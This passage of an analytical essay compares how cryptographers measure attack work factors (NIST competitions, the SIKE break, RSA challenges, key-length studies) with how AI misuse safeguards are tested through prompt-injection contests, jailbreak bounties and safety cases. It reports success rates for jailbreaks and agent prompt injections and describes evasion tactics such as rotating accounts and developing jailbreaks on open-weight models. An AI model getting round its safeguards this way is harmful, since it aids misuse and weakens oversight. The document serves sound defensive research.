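NIST's choices did worse than the schemes it dropped. Bernstein calculates that random picks would have done this badly less than one time in 100. However, the calculation treats failures as independent, and four of the ten broken choices were closely related schemes that were broken together. Bernstein, who co-designed several entries and often criticises NIST, suggests that NIST may have preferred fast schemes, which may be weaker. He also considers that being chosen may attract attackers. In that case, the dropped schemes look better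 partly because fewer people tried to break them, and the competition was working as intended.

### SIKE and Rainbow

Rainbow, a signature scheme proposed in 2005, supports the idea that competitions attract attackers. *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Beullens, 2022) reports that attacks on Rainbow seemed to have stopped improving after 2008, until its entry into NIST's competition prompted new work. Rainbow was one of three remaining signature finalists when Beullens published an attack that recovers a secret key for the smallest second-round version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

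SIKE was broken a few months later. It let two people agree on a secret key, using a 2011 method based on maps between elliptic curves. NIST had advanced it to the fourth round on 5 July 2022, according to Castryck and Decru (2023) in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*. Their attack was public by 30 July. By then Doge Protocol (2022), a member of NIST's discussion forum, had passed on the news in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* that the attack broke the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core.

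The two sides in SIKE send each other extra points on their curves. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to turn those points into a test for whether a guess at part of the secret is right, so an attacker can recover the secret piece by piece. Better software soon cut the attack's running time from an hour to ten minutes. Bernstein reports that a later attack broke the largest version in 11 seconds.

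NIST had not standardised either scheme. Lily Chen, who managed its cryptography group, told FedScoop that SIKE had needed more study before NIST could have enough confidence in it, and that the attack was a positive sign that researchers were taking the work seriously. That is a fair defence of the process, but SIKE had survived 11 years of public scrutiny before the attack, including more than four in the competition.

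NIST is now running another competition for signature schemes. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced the remaining schemes in May, after 18 months of evaluation. They included HAWK, which its designers withdrew after the attack described earlier. The round should last about two years. The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026) reports that teams may update their designs, so the targets aren't completely fixed.

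### Measuring small versions

Nobody can run an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ operations, but analysts can run the same attack on smaller versions and see how the cost grows. The RSA Factoring Challenges provide a graded list of targets for this. They date from 1991, according to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*. Each target is the product of two large primes, and anyone who can find the primes behind an RSA key can break it. For the best-known method, the work to factor a number N grows roughly as

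exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

This formula predicts ratios well, but its absolute figures are unreliable. Factoring RSA-240, a 240-digit number, took about 900 core-years in 2019 (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). The formula predicts 2.7 times as much work for RSA-250, or about 2,400 core-years. CARAMBA, a French research team involved in the record, reported that it took roughly 2,700. Scaling up to the 2,048-bit keys that many websites use gives about 6 × 10¹⁴ core-years.

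The record is now RSA-260, which Eric Lu factored on 3 September 2026 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that a key of that size has 74 bits of security. The same kind of estimate gives a 2,048-bit key about 110 bits, so the extrapolation covers about 36 more bits.

SIKE also had scaled-down challenges, and they show what such an extrapolation can miss. Microsoft (2021) offered prizes for breaking two small versions, $IKEp182 and $IKEp217. In *Revisiting Meet-in-the-Middle Cryptanalysis of SIDH/SIKE*, Udovenko and Vitto solved $IKEp182 in under 10 core-years, using 256 tebibytes of storage. Their attack takes time proportional to the fourth root of a prime whose length in bits is the number in the version's name. Going from 182 bits to 434, the smallest size meant for real use, multiplies the work by 2⁶³, to about 10²⁰ core-years.

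The attack by Castryck and Decru took ten minutes at that size. The extrapolation had predicted, probably well, how much computation the old attack would need, but it contained no information about other attacks. Cost estimates for the old attacks had even led some researchers to call SIKE's parameters too cautious and propose a smaller version that ran 40 percent faster.

### Challenges for image classifiers

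Aleksander Madry's group at MIT set two challenges in 2017 that resemble cipher competitions more closely than most later work does. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, fixed a perturbation budget for each, and invited anyone to lower the networks' accuracy. The group kept the weights secret at first but released them before the end of the year. On MNIST, the group's own gradient attack with many restarts reduced accuracy to just under 90 percent. Four years of outside attempts with full access to the weights lowered that only to about 88 percent. The figure is credible because the target stayed fixed, the attackers knew everything about it, and the scrutiny lasted for years.

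In 2018 a group at Google that included Carlini and Goodfellow proposed the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest, which had no perturbation budget. Defenders would build a classifier to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any picture whose content was obvious to human judges, and one confident mistake would break the defence, much as one successful attack breaks a cipher. A defence that survived for 90 days would win a prize. The contest appears never to have left its warm-up stage, which used a few fixed attacks.

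RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began in 2020, became the standard instead. It tests networks with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks mentioned earlier, and ranks them by their accuracy under attack. At the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, Madry's 2017 network keeps about 44 percent accuracy. By 2024 the best network kept about 74 percent. An attacker willing to fool the network on any picture would have to try 1.8 random pictures on average against Madry's network and 3.8 against the newer one, a gain of 1.1 bits in seven years.

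### Contests with hundreds of attackers

The largest contests now target language models that act as agents, which can read email, browse the web or run code. Many of these contests test prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform owned by Gray Swan. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models for a share of $171,800. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded. On average, each success took about 30 attempts, a work factor of 4.9 bits, and the prize money came to less than $3 per success.

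A later contest on the same platform gave a similar average. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people held 271,588 chats with 13 models and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or one for every 31 chats (5.0 bits). But participants could try an attack several times before submitting it. Counting the 67,634 submissions instead of chats gives one success for every eight (3.0 bits), so the choice of unit changes the figure by two bits.

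Neither average measures the work of finding a new attack. Both mix easy models with hard ones and beginners with experts. The 2025 contest also paid partly for the number of breaks and for speed, so people who had found a working trick had good reason to repeat it. Repeating a trick lowers the average number of attempts per break, even though the trick was no easier to find.

Nasr and colleagues used different incentives in their human contest, which covered 10 models and five defences. The top entrant received $8,000, and each challenge also paid $200 for the shortest working prompt, which others could take by finding a shorter one. This encouraged people to keep shortening attacks that already worked, but a short prompt may still have taken a lot of work to find. The judging was stricter than for the team's automated attacks, which only had to achieve the attacker's goal. In the contest,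 the agent also had to complete the user's task.

Such contests are now held regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week bounty, sponsored by several AI companies, on agents as companies deploy them, and calls the bounty the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

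### Five differences

| Feature | Cipher competitions | RobustBench | Red-teaming contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the target stay fixed? | Mostly, within a round | Yes | Only until the next model or safeguard |
| What do attackers know? | Everything except the key | Usually everything, including the weights | Mainly what the model does in reply |
| What do they gain? | Publications, reputation and the removal of a rival | Publications | Cash, often for many or fast breaks |
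| How long does scrutiny last? | Years, then decades for a winner | Years, but largely from one automated test | Usually two to four weeks at a time |
| Do small versions predict large ones? | Yes, for attacks already known | Only as a trend in accuracy | Nobody has shown that they do |

In the 2026 study, the organisers hid the models' identities as well as their weights. They gave each participant a different set of false names for the models, so that nobody could favour or avoid a particular company. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also makes it harder for attackers to pool what they learn about one target. Cryptanalysts gradually improved their attacks on seven-round AES through that kind of pooling. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, so the targets differed from the products that many people use.

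Holding a contest every few months partly makes up for how short each one is. Attackers gain experience, and tricks that work on one model often work on its successor. But if a new model does better than the last one, the change could come from the model, the tasks or the people who happened to enter. Rerunning the contest on an old, unchanged model would separate these effects and show how quickly the effort needed to break it falls.

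Small networks are also poor stand-ins for large ones. MNIST and CIFAR-10 aren't two sizes of the same problem, as RSA-240 and RSA-250 are. The nearest equivalent is a set of curves that Brian Bartoldson and colleagues fitted in 2024 to the robustness of CIFAR-10 networks trained with different amounts of data and computation. The curves level off at about 90 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. People did no better on the attacked pictures, because some of the changes had altered what the pictures showed. The curves predict how many pictures will survive one attack, but not how much work it would take to break the ones that do.

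### What a standard attack can and can't rank

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every network, with limits on steps and queries that its designers set in advance. The resulting accuracy is the share of pictures that the network still classifies correctly after those attacks. It doesn't measure how long a skilled person would need to find an attack that exploits a weakness specific to the top entry. Entrants can also run AutoAttack before they submit, and keep changing the defence until it scores well. A leaderboard that tested post-quantum schemes only with the generic attacks of 2021 would have ranked SIKE respectably a year before it was broken.

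The case for the RobustBench leaderboard is that a standard automated attack can expose most weak defences. When Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they ran it on more than 50 published networks, without an expert having to spend weeks on each paper. In all but one case they measured lower accuracy than the designers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench also excludes some kinds of defence that its test can't judge well, such as those that rely on randomness, and it can list a lower figure if somebody finds a stronger attack.

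NIST also used an automated test to check whether the output of all 15 AES candidates looked random, but it relied on cryptanalysts to find the serious attacks. RobustBench works well as this kind of automated test. A high ranking on it is a good reason for an expert to attack a network by hand, and the result of that attack would be much better evidence about the work factor than the ranking.

### When does an unclaimed bounty mean something?

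Suppose an attacker would have to spend C dollars' worth of time and computing on an attempt to win a reward of R dollars, and the attempt has probability p of succeeding. The attempt is worth making for the money only if pR is greater than C. If capable people know about the reward and nobody tries, they presumably think C/p is greater than R. Cryptographers use the same ratio of work to success probability, but here it is in dollars and rests on people's guesses about an attack they haven't found.

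Microsoft offered $50,000 for $IKEp217, and nobody claimed it for 13 months. By Udovenko and Vitto's estimates, the old attack would have taken nearly 10,000 core-years, about 1,000 times as much work as on $IKEp182. Even at one cent per core-hour, that comes to almost $900,000, so nobody who had only the old attack would have tried. The lack of claims showed only that nobody both had a far cheaper attack and wanted the prize. Castryck and Decru claimed the money on 22 July 2022. The bounty had put a rough price on finding their attack but not on running it once it was known, and their published code solves the challenge in 85 seconds.

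Some rewards are too small to provide much evidence of robustness, such as the early one for Anthropic's classifiers, which may have worked out at less than $10 an hour. A bounty can also go unclaimed while the system is easy to break if the rules exclude methods a real attacker would use or hide what a real attacker would know, or if the likely winners could earn more by selling or using the attack. Microsoft required winners to describe their algorithm and the computing they used, so a successful claim would show how much work the attack took. Sponsors could ask the same of people who fail, since hours of unsuccessful work by known experts are better evidence than the size of a prize.

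A contest is also more informative if it has several targets with the same rules and prize. If the same entrants break most of the models within days but never break one, their successes show that capable people were trying. When a contest has only one model and nobody claims the prize, it may be that no capable people entered.

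## How large a work factor does a misuse safeguard need?

Bounties and contests can give a rough idea of how much work it takes to break a safeguard. Whether that is enough work depends on who wants to break it, what they would gain and what they could do instead. Cryptographers faced a similar question in the 1990s, when computers had become fast enough to try every key of ciphers that companies still used.

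### Key lengths for five kinds of attacker

In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996), Blaze, Diffie and colleagues estimated the cost of exhaustive key search for attackers ranging from a lone hacker to an intelligence agency. The table shows how long each attacker would have needed, on average, to find a 56-bit key with the fastest hardware it could afford. The last column gives the key length Blaze and colleagues considered necessary in late 1995.

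| Attacker | Budget | Time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker using spare computer time | Almost nothing | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Hacker with one programmable chip | $400 | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

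The agency's budget is 750,000 times the hacker's $400, a difference of 19.5 bits, yet the recommended key lengths differ by 25 bits. Better hardware explains the rest. An organisation that could design its own chips paid $38 for each 56-bit key, while one that bought ready-made chips paid about $5,000.

The agency would have needed 70 days and $19 million to recover a 75-bit key, so it could have recovered only about five a year. Blaze and his co-authors added 14 bits to that length because some information has to stay secret for 20 years and computing power per dollar was doubling every 18 months. They recommended at least 90 bits for new systems.

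In 2001, Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, avoided pricing attackers altogether. One version of *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* explains that it is very hard to identify an organisation's attackers and even harder to gauge their power. They assumed instead that a 56-bit key had been adequate for commercial use until 1982, and calculated how many bits would preserve that margin. With computing power per dollar doubling every 18 months and attackers' budgets every ten years, the key length for year y is

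56 + (y − 1982) × (2/3 + 1/10)

which gives 90 bits for 2026. Official minimums are now higher. Giry (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, lists 112 bits from NIST, 128 from the French and German security agencies and 256 from the US National Security Agency.

Designers can use such large margins because strong encryption takes little more computing than weak encryption. Blaze and colleagues concluded that designers rarely needed to match a cipher's strength to the value of the data. At their 1995 price of $38 to break a 56-bit key, breaking a 128-bit key would have cost about 2 × 10²³ dollars. Even if that price had halved every 18 months for 30 years, it would still be more than a thousand times the world's annual economic output, so a designer who chooses 128 bits doesn't need to know who the attackers are.

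The number of attackers hardly matters for a 50-bit key either. Lenstra and Verheul calculated that if a billion people each guessed a different key, the chance that any of them was right would be about one in a million. By contrast, Gray Swan's testers broke GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical-weapons safeguards on 1.4 percent of single attempts. At that rate, a thousand people trying once each would succeed about 14 times.

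Safeguard designers have no setting that raises the work factor as effectively as key length does in cryptography. Extra computation hasn't reliably added many bits, and very strict filters also refuse many harmless requests. Designers therefore have to aim for a level that is just high enough, and to do that they have to estimate how much effort attackers will put in.

### When does an attacker give up?

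*Risk Under Pressure* argues that attackers have finite budgets and choose attacks by their return on investment, so a defender should try to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than achieve perfect robustness. Let C be the cost of breaking the safeguard, V the expected gain from breaking it, and A the cost of the best other way to get the same help. Breaking the safeguard makes sense only if C is less than both V and A, and the attacker must also be able to afford C.

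V depends on the chance that the whole project succeeds. Someone who would pay $100,000 for certain success, but has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, should spend at most $5,000 on the entire project, including the jailbreak.

An invented population of 1,000 would-be attackers shows the effect of each increase in the cost of getting past a safeguard. The first table groups them by the most they would pay. In this example, attackers who would pay more are also assumed to be more competent.

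| Most they would pay | Attackers | Chance of success for each | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 700 | 0.01% | 0.07 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 200 | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 70 | 0.5% | 0.35 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 25 | 2% | 0.50 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 4 | 10% | 0.40 |
| Over $1 million | 1 | 30% | 0.30 |

A safeguard that costs $100 to break deters 700 people. Each further tenfold increase in cost, or 3.3 bits, deters fewer people, first 200, then 70, 25 and 4. At $10,000, the safeguard deters 97 percent of the attackers but prevents only about a third of the expected successes, because the remaining attackers are the most dangerous. FAR.AI's prices, from about $58 for Grok 4.5 to a lower bound of $14,200 for the models it couldn't break, would cover roughly the first three groups.

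The same attack can also cost different attackers different amounts. In a study of how to protect AI models from theft, the US research organisation RAND (2024) gives the example of a $500,000 estimate for a way to take over the Chrome browser. A state that already has the staff and tools pays far less for each additional attack. *Security Without Detection* (2025) similarly proposes an economic defence for small internet-connected devices that aims to deter attackers who value a target at less than $10,000, but not states whose extra cost per attack is close to zero.

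### The attacker's alternatives

An attacker's easiest alternative may be another company's model. In the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI warns that attackers who are stopped by one model could look for another that helps them. In every domain except biology, the cheapest model to break cost no more than about $200. If that model is good enough for an attacker's purpose, making a competitor's model harder to break won't stop the attacker.

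Another alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The best of these are some months behind the leading closed models, and their safeguards can be weak. The reusable attack described earlier can get Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, to comply with nearly every harmful request.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which examines the economics of finding software flaws, notes that users of open models pay for computing, engineering and checking results instead of query fees. The paper recommends comparing the total cost of reaching the same quality. Suppose each result costs $50 to check. If a strong model is right half the time and a weak one is right one time in 20, checking costs $100 per correct result with the strong model and $1,000 with the weak one.

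Not everyone can find a substitute equally fast. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this with an acquisition rate λ for each group, so that the share still without an adequate substitute after t years is

e^(−λt)

With the paper's assumed rates, 15 percent of well-resourced attackers and 25 percent of ordinary defenders would still lack a substitute after two years, as would nearly all opportunists with no other route. Commey analyzes whether to release a model's weights, but the same calculation suggests that safeguards on a closed model mainly delay opportunists. These safeguards can also delay defenders who have legitimate uses for the blocked help. Safeguards on open models may still deter opportunists, although Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove them.

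A substitute also has to be good enough for the particular task. A model that finds software flaws well may still be unable to carry out an intrusion by itself.

Attackers can also use textbooks, research papers or a human expert instead of AI. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the risk from a protected model with the risk if nobody had deployed it. This comparison gives a rough target for the work factor. Suppose a project takes a novice 1,000 hours without AI and 600 hours with an unprotected model. A safeguard that takes 400 hours to evade removes the model's whole advantage, and a stronger one would not slow that person further. If the next model cuts the project to 100 hours, the safeguard has to take 900 hours to evade.

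A human expert is harder to include in such a calculation. The attacker has to find one willing to help, and anyone they approach might go to the police.

States can also steal the model. RAND notes that anyone who steals the weights can run the model without restrictions or monitoring and has to pay only for the computing. A state therefore has no reason to spend more on jailbreaking the model than it would cost to steal it.

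### Is it worth exceeding the cheapest alternative?

A safeguard that costs more to break than the cheapest of these alternatives may add little protection, because attackers will switch. It could still matter, though, because the alternative is usually worse. The next table shows expected successes a year in the invented population under each view, assuming that an unprotected model is available for $1,000. Attackers who can afford to break the protected model do so, and the others use the alternative if they can afford it.

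| Cost to break the protected model | No alternative | An equally good alternative | An alternative with a tenth of the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| $10,000 | 1.20 | 1.55 | 1.24 |
| $100,000 | 0.70 | 1.55 | 0.79 |
| $1 million | 0.30 | 1.55 | 0.43 |

If an attacker has an equally good alternative to the model, raising the cost of breaking the safeguard from $1,000 to $1 million prevents no harm. If the alternative gives the attacker a tenth of the chance of success, the same increase prevents about 90 percent as much harm as it would if there were no alternative.

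*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that protecting a closed model can matter even when open models generally perform as well. The closed model may run on faster hardware or have better tools. It may also be better at one part of a task, so an attacker could use the open model for the harmful parts and the closed one for the rest.

The second reading seems right only while a model is much more capable than any unprotected model. A developer who uses it to justify an expensive safeguard should recheck that justification whenever a strong open model appears.

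### Why minutes are enough for a safe

Burglary safes have much smaller work factors than ciphers, and their owners accept this. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) reports that the best ratings from Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing company, are for 15, 30 and 60 minutes. According to the retailer Safe & Vault Store, these ratings count only the time testers spend working with tools. The testers have good equipment and laboratory conditions, so a real burglary usually takes longer.

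Such ratings are useful because an alarm brings help, and the owner can use the rating to work out how fast that help must arrive. A 30-minute safe is strong enough if the guards arrive within ten minutes, but even a 60-minute safe only delays the burglar if nobody is coming. Blaze wrote in 2004 that information security had nothing close to these measurements.

Locks on safes are rated to resist attack for longer than the safes themselves. The most resistant class of lock is meant to withstand expert manipulation for at least 20 hours, because an attacker can work on a lock quietly and over several visits. An attacker can search for a jailbreak just as quietly, by sending a few prompts a day from different accounts, or by developing the attack on a private copy of an open model and trying it on the protected model only at the end.

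A safeguard that takes hours to break protects a model only if the company notices the attempts and closes the accounts. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 refused requests to find a working jailbreak, and the company closes an account after 20 refusals. The attacker then needs 50 accounts. If each account takes five minutes to open, opening them all adds about four hours to the attack. If an identity check raises that to two days per account, it adds 100 days. In both cases the work factor, measured in queries, is about 10 bits.

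The company also has to fix the weakness, because other people can copy a published jailbreak at once, and closing the first attacker's account doesn't stop them. By contrast, a burglar who opens one safe still has to open the next. Blaze noted that physical security is rarely open to an attack that is cheap, low-risk, valuable and easy to repeat.

Closing an account also comes too late if the attacker already has the answers, unless using them takes a long time. How quickly a developer must respond therefore depends on the harm.

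### What a safety case requires

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows the British Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For misuse, it distinguishes two kinds. An inability case is an argument that the model can't provide dangerous help and so needs no safeguard. A control case is an argument that safeguards reduce the risk enough, so it needs evidence of how strong they are.

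Clymer and colleagues work through a hypothetical case of the second kind. Their attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. They assume experts have already judged that the model adds serious risk only by helping such people. This novice could afford FAR.AI's floor of $14,200, so that figure couldn't support such a case by itself.

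The developer first pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. After each hour of work, it records how many requests each member has fulfilled, giving partial credit for answers less useful than an unprotected model's. Closing the red team's accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells members when it would have closed one and adds the time needed to open another, which a separate team measures.

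The next step converts this time into risk. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) the number of days spent evading safeguards to fulfil r requests. The chance of success with the protected model, p_post, is related to the chance with the unprotected one, p_pre, by

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

If evading the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the project, a novice who gives up after 30 days gets only as far as one facing no safeguards would in 15. The risk model then averages the chance of success across novices who would give up after different lengths of time, and multiplies that average by the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success. The added risk is this result minus the result of the same calculation for a world without the AI model.

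The work factor must be large enough to keep this added risk below a limit the developer sets in advance. In the invented population above, if nobody could succeed without the model and the limit were one success a year, breaking the safeguard would have to cost between $10,000 and $100,000.

Clymer and colleagues also include a response time. They assume that a developer can repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk rise. In their example simulation, a universal jailbreak completely defeats the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to pass the limit because novices need time to turn answers into harm. A one-month response is therefore fast enough. It would be too slow for a harm that takes a few days, and they don't offer a solution for such cases.

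The hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and updates its filters every 24 hours. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might pay. These purchases would take the cheapest attacks off the market, although a seller can still sell the same jailbreak to someone else.

The method's main weakness is that its inputs are hard to measure, especially how long would-be attackers will persist and how often they try. Clymer's group calls it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also assumes that the AI model changes only the time an attacker needs. Its advantage is that it shows which estimates the answer depends on, so people can dispute each one separately.

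### Minimum standards and attacker categories

Several AI companies have published policies that, as RAND describes them, match a model's capabilities and risks to a set of safety requirements. Under one such policy, Anthropic activated stronger protections, called ASL-3, for a new model in 2025. A capability threshold determines when a company needs stronger safeguards, but not how many hours or dollars an attack on them should take.

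FAR.AI considers full robustness hard to define because attackers vary and look for the weakest point. The Minimal Standard in its *AI Security Leaderboard* requires only that models withstand common, easily found jailbreaks that other companies already block with publicly described methods. A model can pass and still be insecure, but failing shows that its developer left out known protections. If every company met the standard, attackers would need more work to break even the weakest commercial model, which no company can achieve by strengthening only its own.

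RAND bases its security levels for protecting a model's weights from theft on the attacker, as Blaze and his co-authors did for keys. It defines five categories of attacker by their resources and skills, and matches a security level to each. The top category covers operations with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. RAND asked specialists to rate how feasible 38 kinds of attack were for each category, on a scale from 1 to 5. A security level generally includes defences against every attack that scored above 1 for its category. The specialists agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones.

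Each score describes a single operation, and repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds, so the level a developer needs also depends on how many attackers it expects. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report that applies the same five-level scheme to research secrets, describes its framework as conditional rather than prescriptive. The framework sets out the protection needed against a given attacker, but the developer must decide which attackers to plan for. For a misuse safeguard, these are probably attackers in the lower categories, since those in the highest one may be able to steal the weights or build a comparable model themselves.
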